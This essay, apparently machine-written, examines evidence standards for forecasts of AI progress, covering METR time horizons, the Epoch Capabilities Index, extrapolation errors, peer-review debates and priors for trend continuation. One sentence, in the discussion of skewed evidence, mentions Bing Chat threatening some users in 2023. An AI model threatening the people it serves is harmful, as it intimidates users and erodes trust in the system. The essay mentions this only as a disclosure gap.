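# Evidence standards for claims about AI progress: sources, trend extrapolation and the errors of weak premises

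## From a source to a forecast: the steps and where they can fail

Claims about AI progress concern what artificial intelligence can do, how fast it is improving, or when it will reach some further level of ability. Most are now about large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the strongest models and publish some of their own measurements. Outside groups also test the models. The nonprofit METR studies how well models handle long tasks on their own, and the research group Epoch AI collects and combines test results from many sources.

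Forecasts built on these results can affect safety decisions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a further step: each company would adopt common limits based partly on a measure of progress, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If the measure is a poor guide to ability, such a limit takes effect too early or too late.

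Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks, and its scores then no longer show which of two strong models is better. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, so a single benchmark is of little use for tracking progress over a decade. Many of the numbers in current forecasts come from three measures that cover longer periods.

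### Three measures of progress

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025. They paid professionals to complete software and research tasks and timed them, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script among four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a tool that simulates financial trades takes eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works.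 AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI produces it by combining 41 benchmarks, which it links through models tested on several of them. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on a set of school-level maths problems in 2023 and 1% on a harder set of competition problems. GPT-5 later scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on a harder set still. A statistical model uses many such overlaps to estimate a capability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a slope *α* for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the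 benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only comparisons between scores have meaning. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It involves no tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 10% gives 2.3. The score is the average loss over every word or word fragment in a long text. Pachocki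 argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this measure to compare their models. He also released OpenAI's figures, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe as covering 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). From GPT-3.5 to the later model, the typical probability given to the right next piece of text therefore rose from about 37% to about 47%. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers and completed tasks.

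### The five steps

A forecast of AI progress usually involves five steps. First, a source reports a result. Second, someone interprets the result as a measure of an ability. Third, a researcher fits a trend to results over time. Fourth, a forecaster extends the trend past the last data point. Fifth, someone infers a consequence from the extended trend. One author may take all five steps in a paragraph, or several authors may divide them without checking each other's work. Each step adds premises, which are statements the forecast takes as given, and each step is prone to a particular error.

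When a second writer reports a result, the usual error is to attribute to the source something it did not report. In November 2026 METR published a large update of its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying another outlet's article, reported that the original plot had shown task length doubling every four months. METR's original plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. The error is easy to miss because four months is close to a figure METR later calculated from newer models only.

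A test result is evidence of an ability only to the degree that the test has construct validity, meaning that it captures the ability it is said to measure. The typical error is to read a score as evidence of a broader skill than the test required. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. A reader who took the score as the share of usable repairs would have overestimated that share about twofold. The same error can also hide progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Anyone who compared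 the two models by loss alone would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

A fitted trend depends on which results go into it, but writers often quote one slope as "the" trend without giving its period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, gives a doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the result. For models since 2023, METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days, compared with 131 for the newer set. None of these figures is a mistake. The shorter periods describe recent progress more closely but include fewer models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven models.

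Extrapolation means extending a pattern found in data beyond the range of the data. It goes wrong most often when a forecaster treats the extended part of the line as if it were as well supported as the rest. Epoch AI's ECI figures provide a clear example. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the slower line, fitted to models released between March 2023 and February 2025, had continued, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, but the best model that month scored 162. Epoch AI now extends the faster line to 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176, and marks every date after June 2026 as beyond the fitted range. That interval allows for noise in the scores and scatter around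 the line, but not for another change of slope in either direction.

A trend can also flatten. Many processes follow a sigmoid, a curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. METR fits an exponential to the time horizon because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that a sigmoid fitted to the early part alone could put the ceiling almost anywhere, since small differences in the data would move it a great deal. The data therefore cannot yet be used to rule out a ceiling or estimate where one would be.

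The last step adds premises that the trend does not contain, and the typical error is to leave them unstated. METR notes, against a common misreading, that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no automatic test can score. Tadepalli (2026) considers a much larger consequence in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but states the premises. The paper examines whether AI that helps with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. Tadepalli assumes a particular distribution of research tasks by length, which turns the time-horizon trend into a growth rate for the share of research that AI can do. The model also needs an estimate of how quickly AI research output per unit of computing improves,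 which the time horizon does not supply. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulated cases, and uncertainty about the rate of improvement alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so an argument for an intelligence explosion based only on the horizon trend would omit the premise that matters most.

### How an error carries into a date

A short calculation shows how much such errors matter. If a quantity keeps a constant doubling time, the time it needs to reach a target is

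time = doubling time × log2(target ÷ start)

where log2 gives the number of doublings between the start and the target. Take as a start the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, which a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), puts at about 12 hours. For the target take 167 hours, a working month. Kwa and colleagues chose that length partly because new employees begin to be productive after about a month, so an AI with such a horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a new employee does.

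The target is about 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, the model's successors would reach it after about 27 months, in spring 2028. At METR's rate of one every 131 days, they would reach it after about 16 months, in June 2027. The table shows how both dates change when a premise is wrong.

| Premises | Doublings needed | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Months at a 131-day doubling time |
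|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 12 hours, as reported | 3.8 | 27 | 16 |
| True start is 6 hours | 4.8 | 34 | 21 |
| Ability needed lags the measured one by a factor of 40 | 9.1 | 64 | 39 |
| Both errors together | 10.1 | 71 | 44 |

If the starting horizon is overstated by a factor of two, the forecast needs one more doubling, which takes seven months at the slower rate and a little over four at the faster. Errors of that size are realistic. In METR's January revision, the horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. But because growth is exponential, even a tenfold error in the start adds only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower rate. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they write that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend still points to AI handling days-long or weeks-long software tasks within a decade.

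The factor of 40 represents a mismatch at the second step. Suppose the forecast is about everyday work with unclear goals, and the longest such tasks models can handle are a fortieth as long as those they handle on the tests. The forecast then starts at 18 minutes, and reaching a month takes 5.3 more doublings, which adds 37 months at the slower rate. Gaps this large are plausible, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The correction in the table assumes that the lagging ability doubles as fast as the measured one. If it grows more slowly, the gap widens every year and the added delay is longer than 37 months.

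An error in the doubling time, by contrast, multiplies the whole waiting period, so the choice of doubling time at the third step matters more for distant targets. Using seven months instead of 131 days moves the date by less than a year in the first row of the table and by about two years in the third.

No adjustment helps if the measure does not track the ability at all. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. If a month of research depends mainly on that kind of judgement, and this judgement does not improve as horizons on automatically scored tasks lengthen, the formula still gives spring 2028, but the date means nothing. The same is true if the horizon levels off below 167 hours.

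Errors in premises therefore differ in kind as well as size, and forecasters' published uncertainty mostly covers the smaller ones. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend to estimate the date of a one-month horizon, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval reflects the limited number of tasks, test runs and models, and some choices of method. They say most of their uncertainty lies outside it, in possible changes to the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work.

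People who make or judge these forecasts respond to the problem in different ways. Some say a strong claim about AI progress, whether of rapid advance or stagnation, needs evidence that others have tested and corroborated. Others say a steady trend should be the default forecast, and anyone who predicts a departure from it should give a reason. A third group says forecasters should model what drives the trend, such as computing power, research effort and AI's own contribution to research, because the trend will change when those do.

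## The case for requiring tested and corroborated evidence

People who ask for tested and corroborated evidence are mostly responding to forecasts that very powerful AI is only a few years away. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* is one detailed statement of their position. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with limited money and time, many of whom now give priority to the risks of AI. The post, written by someone who has worked as a peer reviewer, criticizes people for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, with hardly any evidence.

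The author uses "evidence" in a narrow sense. A clarification from January 2026 ties the word to evidence-based policy making, where it means rigorous results that withstand wide scrutiny and replication, as opposed to opinion, intuition and anecdote. Commenters argued largely about whether that sense is too narrow.

### Narratives, ad hoc models and mismatched evidence

The author finds three faults in arguments for AGI within a few years. One is reliance on narrative arguments, which present forecasts as stories, parables or extended metaphors. Readers find the ending probable because each event follows naturally from the last. But the forecast holds only if the causes in the story also operate in the real world, and telling the story well is not evidence that they do. The author's main examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress with forecasting models attached, and *If Anyone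 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

A parable from the book can be read to support opposite conclusions. A king wants gold made from lead and threatens to execute any alchemist who fails, along with the alchemist's whole village, yet many still try. The author took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which the author thinks impossible, and the king's threat to stand for the bankruptcy of companies that fail to deliver it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, and the king to stand for AI killing everyone. The author accepts that stories can help people understand evidence. Readers can also check a story later if it includes dates, but the evidence then comes from the check, not the story.

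The next fault is the ad hoc predictive model, which a forecaster builds for a particular question without support from established research. The author compares such models to the budgets that city politicians draw up for a proposed railway. Supporters assume that many drivers will switch to trains and that many workplaces will open near the stations, opponents assume that few will, and each side's spreadsheet supports its own view. The author does not accuse *AI 2027* of bad faith, but thinks its model has the same weakness, because its assumptions come from intuition and remain guesses even when put into a formula. The author thinks non-experts should be very sceptical of any predictive model that lacks academic consensus.

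One commenter replied that the post did not meet its own standard, since it cited only two blog posts against *AI 2027* and described no specific error. The author answered that academics had barely discussed *AI 2027*, so there was no academic literature to cite. That answer weakens the advice to non-experts, because a lack of consensus may only mean that no academic has examined the question. Modelers can also earn some trust for a new model by showing how much its result depends on its assumptions, as Tadepalli does in speculative simulations of an intelligence explosion.

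The last fault is evidence mismatch, which means using evidence for one claim to support a different one. The author's example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the author's summary, Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that AI systems perform like a "smart high-schooler" on some tasks and concludes that they will reach PhD level on all tasks. He connects the two with the idea that current models are "hobbled" and that removing the obstacles would extend their abilities to the remaining tasks. Without further premises, evidence about some tasks supports neither the jump to a higher level nor the jump to all tasks. To test the idea of hobbling, a researcher would have to remove a particular obstacle and measure what changed.

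The prediction has since come partly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on research published before December 2025, found that leading systems answered PhD-level science questions as well as experts in the subject but struggled to count objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Readers in 2024 could not have told from the "smart high-schooler" premise which tasks AI would perform at expert level.

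The author sees the same mismatch when people use METR's time horizon to forecast AGI, because the tasks cover a limited domain in which software can check the answers. Benchmarks in general suffer from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. A developer can train a model on tasks like those in the test, and the score then rises faster than the underlying ability. Definitions can also cause a mismatch, as in the forecasting site Metaculus's question on the date of AGI. The author argues that a system short of AGI could meet the question's criteria, so the forecasts may be about something else.

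The author goes too far in concluding from this that METR's trend is no evidence of progress in other domains. The time horizon rises closely in step with the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, so it gives some evidence of performance beyond METR's own tasks. It gives much less evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

### What it takes to test a claim

The author thinks the real test of a study comes after publication, when other researchers criticise it, build on it or try to repeat it. Peer review removes the worst papers, so reviewed work is the safest choice for a reader who cannot judge the methods. But the author does not treat peer review as the standard, and cites unreviewed papers with sound methods and knows of reviewed ones with grave errors. The author would like other groups to replicate METR's study with better methods, and knew of none that had done so.

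*EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (Bouchard, 2026) argues that effective altruist organisations should pay outside experts to review research proposals as well as finished drafts, since flaws are much easier to fix at the proposal stage. Bouchard thinks METR could have avoided some errors in its time-horizon work this way and disclosed others more clearly. Better research would also be more persuasive to officials and scholars outside the movement, most of whom do not expect AGI soon. A commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* adds that journal reviewers check the wording of conclusions as well as the methods, and thinks they would have made *AI 2027* state from the outset that its forecast rests on its writers' own judgement.

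Others doubt that peer review deserves this trust. Bouchard's main critic in the comments points to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. Studies of priming, the idea that small cues change people's behaviour without their noticing, looked so solid that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told readers they had to believe them. Many later failed to replicate. The blogger dynomight writes in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* that authors who expect review use obscure language, cite anyone who might review the paper, hide its flaws and take ten times as long as they should. Review also achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. The philosopher David Thorstad commented under Bouchard's post that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, used to commission academic reviews of its reports and did not always act on the critical ones.

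These are good reasons not to treat peer review as proof, but weaker reasons to do without it. As another commenter pointed out, a field that lets errors through needs more checking.

Delay is a more serious problem for claims about AI progress. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician who commented under Bouchard's post, says that review usually takes at least six months and sometimes years. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. By the time a journal publishes a measurement of the best models, few people may still use them. Methods go out of date more slowly than measurements, which supports Bouchard's idea of reviewing proposals.

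Public comment is much faster. Bouchard's post originally recommended a paid review service because Bouchard thought the academic publisher Wiley owned it. Torres Latorre discovered within a day that Wiley did not, and Bouchard corrected the post. But this kind of checking works only if a knowledgeable reader happens to look.

By May 2026, others had done some of the replication that the Finnish author wanted. In the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), Matrice Jacobine cited other organisations that had found time horizons doubling about every four months on very different tasks. Bouchard objected that one of these organisations had used METR's method and so would repeat any faults in it. Jacobine replied that it had used different tasks and different people to set the human times.

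Using new tasks and new people shows that the growth does not come from METR's particular selection, but it cannot reveal a fault in the method. Another of the studies came from FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bouchard noted that the study gave full marks to any above-average work and that every prompt had to contain all the information the task required, which is rare in real jobs. Exponential growth on well-specified tasks is therefore better corroborated than it was in January, but the claim that it extends to ordinary work is not.

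### Whether limited evidence counts

The main critic objects above all that sceptics offer no neutral criterion for what counts as evidence. METR's tasks differ from real jobs, but medical researchers learn from laboratory animals and cells in a dish, which also differ from human patients. Benchmarks are an ordinary machine learning tool, and nobody invented them to argue for short timelines.

The author replied that evidence means high-quality studies that withstand scrutiny. To the critic, this definition leaves out everything between such studies and pseudoscience, including new results that nobody has had time to examine. It also lets the meaning of "evidence" shift. The author opens the post by accusing forecasters of a "thorough lack of any evidence", which most readers will take to mean that they have none. The clarified charge is only that they have little rigorous evidence.

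The author argues that without a minimum standard of evidence, anyone could use a weak argument and a large enough consequence to justify anything. A creationist, for example, could call the complexity of life "limited evidence" for a designer and then demand action because so much is at stake. But the author also grants that some rigorous studies provide "meager evidence" about AI risk. The two sides therefore agree that evidence comes in degrees, and disagree about whether evidence below some level should influence a decision at all.

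The critic adds that keeping the status quo is also a decision with consequences, and that waiting does not make that decision evidence-based. The author answers that a donor who declines to fund AI work can spend the money on a cause with proven benefits. This reply is strong for a charity with a fixed budget, though good evidence that one cause works does not show that it does more good than another. The critic compares two stocks, one very likely to return between 1% and 2% and the other between 0% and 10%. The second is less certain but probably has the higher expected return. The author's reply is also weaker for governments, because a legislature considering audits of AI companies is rarely choosing between them and a proven health programme.

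### How much evidence a decision needs

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), initiated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, contains the best-known description of the problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma". According to the report, policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of AI advances before much scientific evidence exists. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

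The Finnish author objects that the passage uses emotive phrases such as "impending risk" even though the writers admit that the evidence is limited, and that it treats acting without sufficient evidence as a serious option. The critic correctly replies that the passage compares limited evidence with stronger evidence and never suggests doing without evidence.

The author's own policy is also less strict than the objection implies, because the evidence it requires rises with the cost of the action and the strangeness of the claim. Finland prepares for unknown crises by ensuring that critical services can continue, and the author would include hypothetical AI threats in that work because doing so costs little and would help greatly in a crisis. Drastic measures aimed specifically at AI would need more evidence, and the claim that AI threatens human existence would need "extraordinary evidence".

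Bengio and colleagues redefine the dilemma in the 2026 edition. They now say it arises because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, and their definition no longer mentions sudden leaps or impending risk. They also see more risk in acting too early, since early measures may be harmful as well as ineffective and may become entrenched. They report that harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical support, while evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

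Some companies have already acted on limited evidence. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, though they had not shown that the models would do so. They put the burden of proof on showing that the models were safe, at least when deciding on a precaution that was practical to take.

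*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a broader challenge to high standards of evidence. It responds to politicians, investors and researchers who had called for AI policy based on evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

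Casper and colleagues first argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and after Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Effects on society are harder to measure in a laboratory than a model's test scores. A record of success can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen authors had ties to companies that their article did not disclose. The history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that any particular request for evidence is made in bad faith, and a conflict of interest does not refute an argument.

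The second argument from Casper and colleagues is more useful because it separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on computing power and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. If a registration rule covers too many companies, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

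The measures would also help outside forecasters of AI progress, who otherwise depend on what companies choose to publish. One objection is that the requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, though this is little evidence about the burden on smaller companies. Another objection is that the reports could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

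Bommasani's group does not appear to have answered them directly, although all seventeen authors and three others published another article on evidence-based AI policy in *Science* later in 2025. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since the group applied its high standard to highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues accept a similar caution for substantive rules. They still disagree about how much each policy commits a government to, and how long a government should wait for research that nobody is obliged to produce.

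### Discounting weak evidence

There is a standard way to give weak evidence some influence without taking it at face value. Suppose someone is comparing projects whose true benefits, on some scale, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the prior, meaning what the person expects before seeing evidence about a particular project. A study then gives an estimate with a random error of variance *v*. The best estimate after combining the two is

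adjusted estimate = study's estimate × 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of 0. The larger the error, the stronger the pull.

| Study's estimate | Error variance | Adjusted estimate | Chance that the true benefit exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | – | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 16% |

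An estimate of 3 from a weak study shrinks to 0.3, but the study still raises the chance of a large benefit from 16% to 23%, and ignoring it would lose that information. The same estimate from a better study shrinks only to 1.5. The last row shows how to answer the creationist analogy without a minimum standard, because a huge claim has almost no influence when the uncertainty grows along with the size of the claim.

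A less certain project can still rank higher after the discount. Suppose a well-tested project has an estimate of 1 and an error variance of 0.1, which gives an adjusted estimate of 0.91. It ranks above the project at 0.3 but below the one at 1.5, even though the latter's error variance is ten times as large. The main critic in the forum discussion argued that uncertain estimates deserve a discount, which advocates of work on AI risk often fail to apply, but that either side can still come out ahead once it is applied.

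Another commenter thought the more certain cause was the better choice because of the optimiser's curse: people who compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The commenter's rule of thumb was that if one cause is ten times as certain as another, the less certain one should get a hundredth of the weight. Under the formula, this rule is roughly right only when both estimates are very noisy. If "ten times as certain" means typical errors of 1 and 10, the weights differ about 50-fold. If it means errors of 0.1 and 1, they differ only twofold.

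The formula has two limits that matter for AI. It adjusts for random error but not bias, so it cannot correct a model whose builder chose the assumptions to reach a particular answer. This supports the Finnish author's suspicion of ad hoc models. The result also depends on the prior. If the true benefits varied more widely, with a variance of 9 instead of 1, the weak study's estimate would shrink to 1.5 instead of 0.3. People who agree about a study's quality can therefore still disagree about what to conclude from it.

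Writers disagree about where the prior for AI progress should lie. Schubert argues that cautious people used to have good reason to dismiss short timelines as speculation, but that measured trends in AI's abilities and revenue have moved the burden of proof to those who expect very long timelines. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that in 2015 he distrusted arguments for transformative AI because they relied on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, and he now thinks this made him bad at predicting what followed. This is a single case, which he chose because the speculation succeeded, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of speculation that went badly wrong.

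### Responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is sceptical of what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. That would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Because such events are rare, Williams starts from a low prior and, like the Finnish author, asks for extraordinary evidence before raising it.

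A responsible sceptic, as he defines the term, accepts how quickly AI's capabilities have grown. Such a sceptic does not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they already do, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

The requirement for tested and corroborated evidence applies equally to claims of stagnation and of rapid advance. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others verified the proof independently within days. The proof had passed a severe test long before any journal could have reviewed it, so a sceptic who waited for publication would have been ignoring good evidence.

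Williams knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he argues that sceptics must allow that its supporters may be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. In his view, the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly and have more uneven abilities than supporters expect, and that society will change more gradually.

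## The case for expecting a steady trend to continue

Unlike Williams, who starts from a low prior, supporters of trend extrapolation start from the measurements. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that the sensible default for AI is to expect a trend to continue.

Alexander accepts that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", but he objects when people use the slogan to dismiss charts that show AI approaching some alarming level. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply until the infection starts to run out of people to infect. The airspeed record rose as each generation of engine improved, reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The last, the ramjet, stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. But growth that must eventually slow can still continue for now, and Alexander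 thinks forecasters tend to predict the slowdown too early.

### Forecasts that called the turn too early

One of his examples is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. He writes that in countries where the rate is falling steadily, the UN repeatedly predicts that the fall will slow, but the rate keeps falling as before.

The UN's figures partly support him. The United Nations (2024) expected 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it had a decade earlier, a cut of 6%, and acknowledged that birth rates in some countries were lower than it had anticipated. Its projections still assume that birth rates will recover in some countries. An OECD table based on them shows Italy's fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates) rising from 1.21 to 1.40, and Germany's from 1.45 to 1.56.

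*Whiff After Whiff* (2024) finds that UN projections since 2010 poorly matched the outcome in the countries whose fertility fell most between 2010 and 2019. That method overstates the fault, because forecasts for the countries with the largest falls will turn out too high even if the forecasters had no bias. Our World in Data finds that most UN projections of total world population came close, including some from the 1960s. Total population is easier to predict, because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive already.

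South Korea has had the world's lowest fertility rate, and forecasters there have wrongly predicted both a recovery and a continued fall. An analysis from the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, projected a recovery to about 1.7 by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.75. In 2021 the national statistical office forecast a low of 0.70 in 2024, followed by a rise. Two years later it dropped its forecast of an early recovery and predicted a continued fall to 0.65 in 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

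The decline ended almost at once, and the fertility rate rose to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The office's later forecast was therefore 0.15 too low. Its earlier forecast, the kind that Alexander criticises, put the low point one year late but was otherwise much closer. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that by September 2026 births had risen for 27 months in a row and the quarterly fertility rate had reached 0.9. Marriages fell by 11.7% that month, so the recovery may not last.

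Alexander says that the decline in fertility may have reversed in South Korea but not in Colombia or Chile. Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*, quotes figures from the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which Colombia's fertility rate had fallen to 1.06.

His second case is solar power. He writes that official forecasters predicted every year that new installations would level off, but that installations kept growing at the same rate. His evidence is a chart by A.E. Hoekstra, who compared successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* with the outcome. (Alexander expands WEO as "World Energy Organization", but the *Outlook* is the International Energy Agency's annual report.) The agency says its projections are scenarios based on stated policies, not forecasts. If Hoekstra's chart is right, anyone who used them as forecasts would have been too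 low year after year, but part of that error would come from misreading the scenarios as forecasts.

Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters failed, and he calls the list a hall of fame. It shows that experts can predict a turn in a trend too early several times in a row, but measuring how often they do so would require a sample of trends chosen before anyone knew how they would end.

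### A default for trends nobody understands

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible. Forecasters only partly understand AI. They know what data centres cost, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and they barely understand why larger models perform better so predictably.

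For someone who knows nothing about a process, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, which holds that the process will typically continue for about as long as it has already. In his example, a geyser is very unlikely to erupt within the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but quite likely to if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend lasts *T* years in total, and an observer arrives at a random moment in that span, when it has lasted *t* years. The elapsed share, *t* ÷ *T*, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *s* more years if *T* is less than *t* + *s*, which means that the elapsed share is above *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). The chance of that is

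chance of ending within *s* years = 1 − *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*) = *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, a common starting point for the "scaling era", in which companies improved models mainly by making them larger. That gives *t* = 7 and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The median time remaining is seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but under this formula the average is infinite because very long trends carry so much weight. The 90% range for the time remaining is very wide, from four months to 133 years.

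The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Start of the trend | Years by mid-2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest | 14 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% | 75% |

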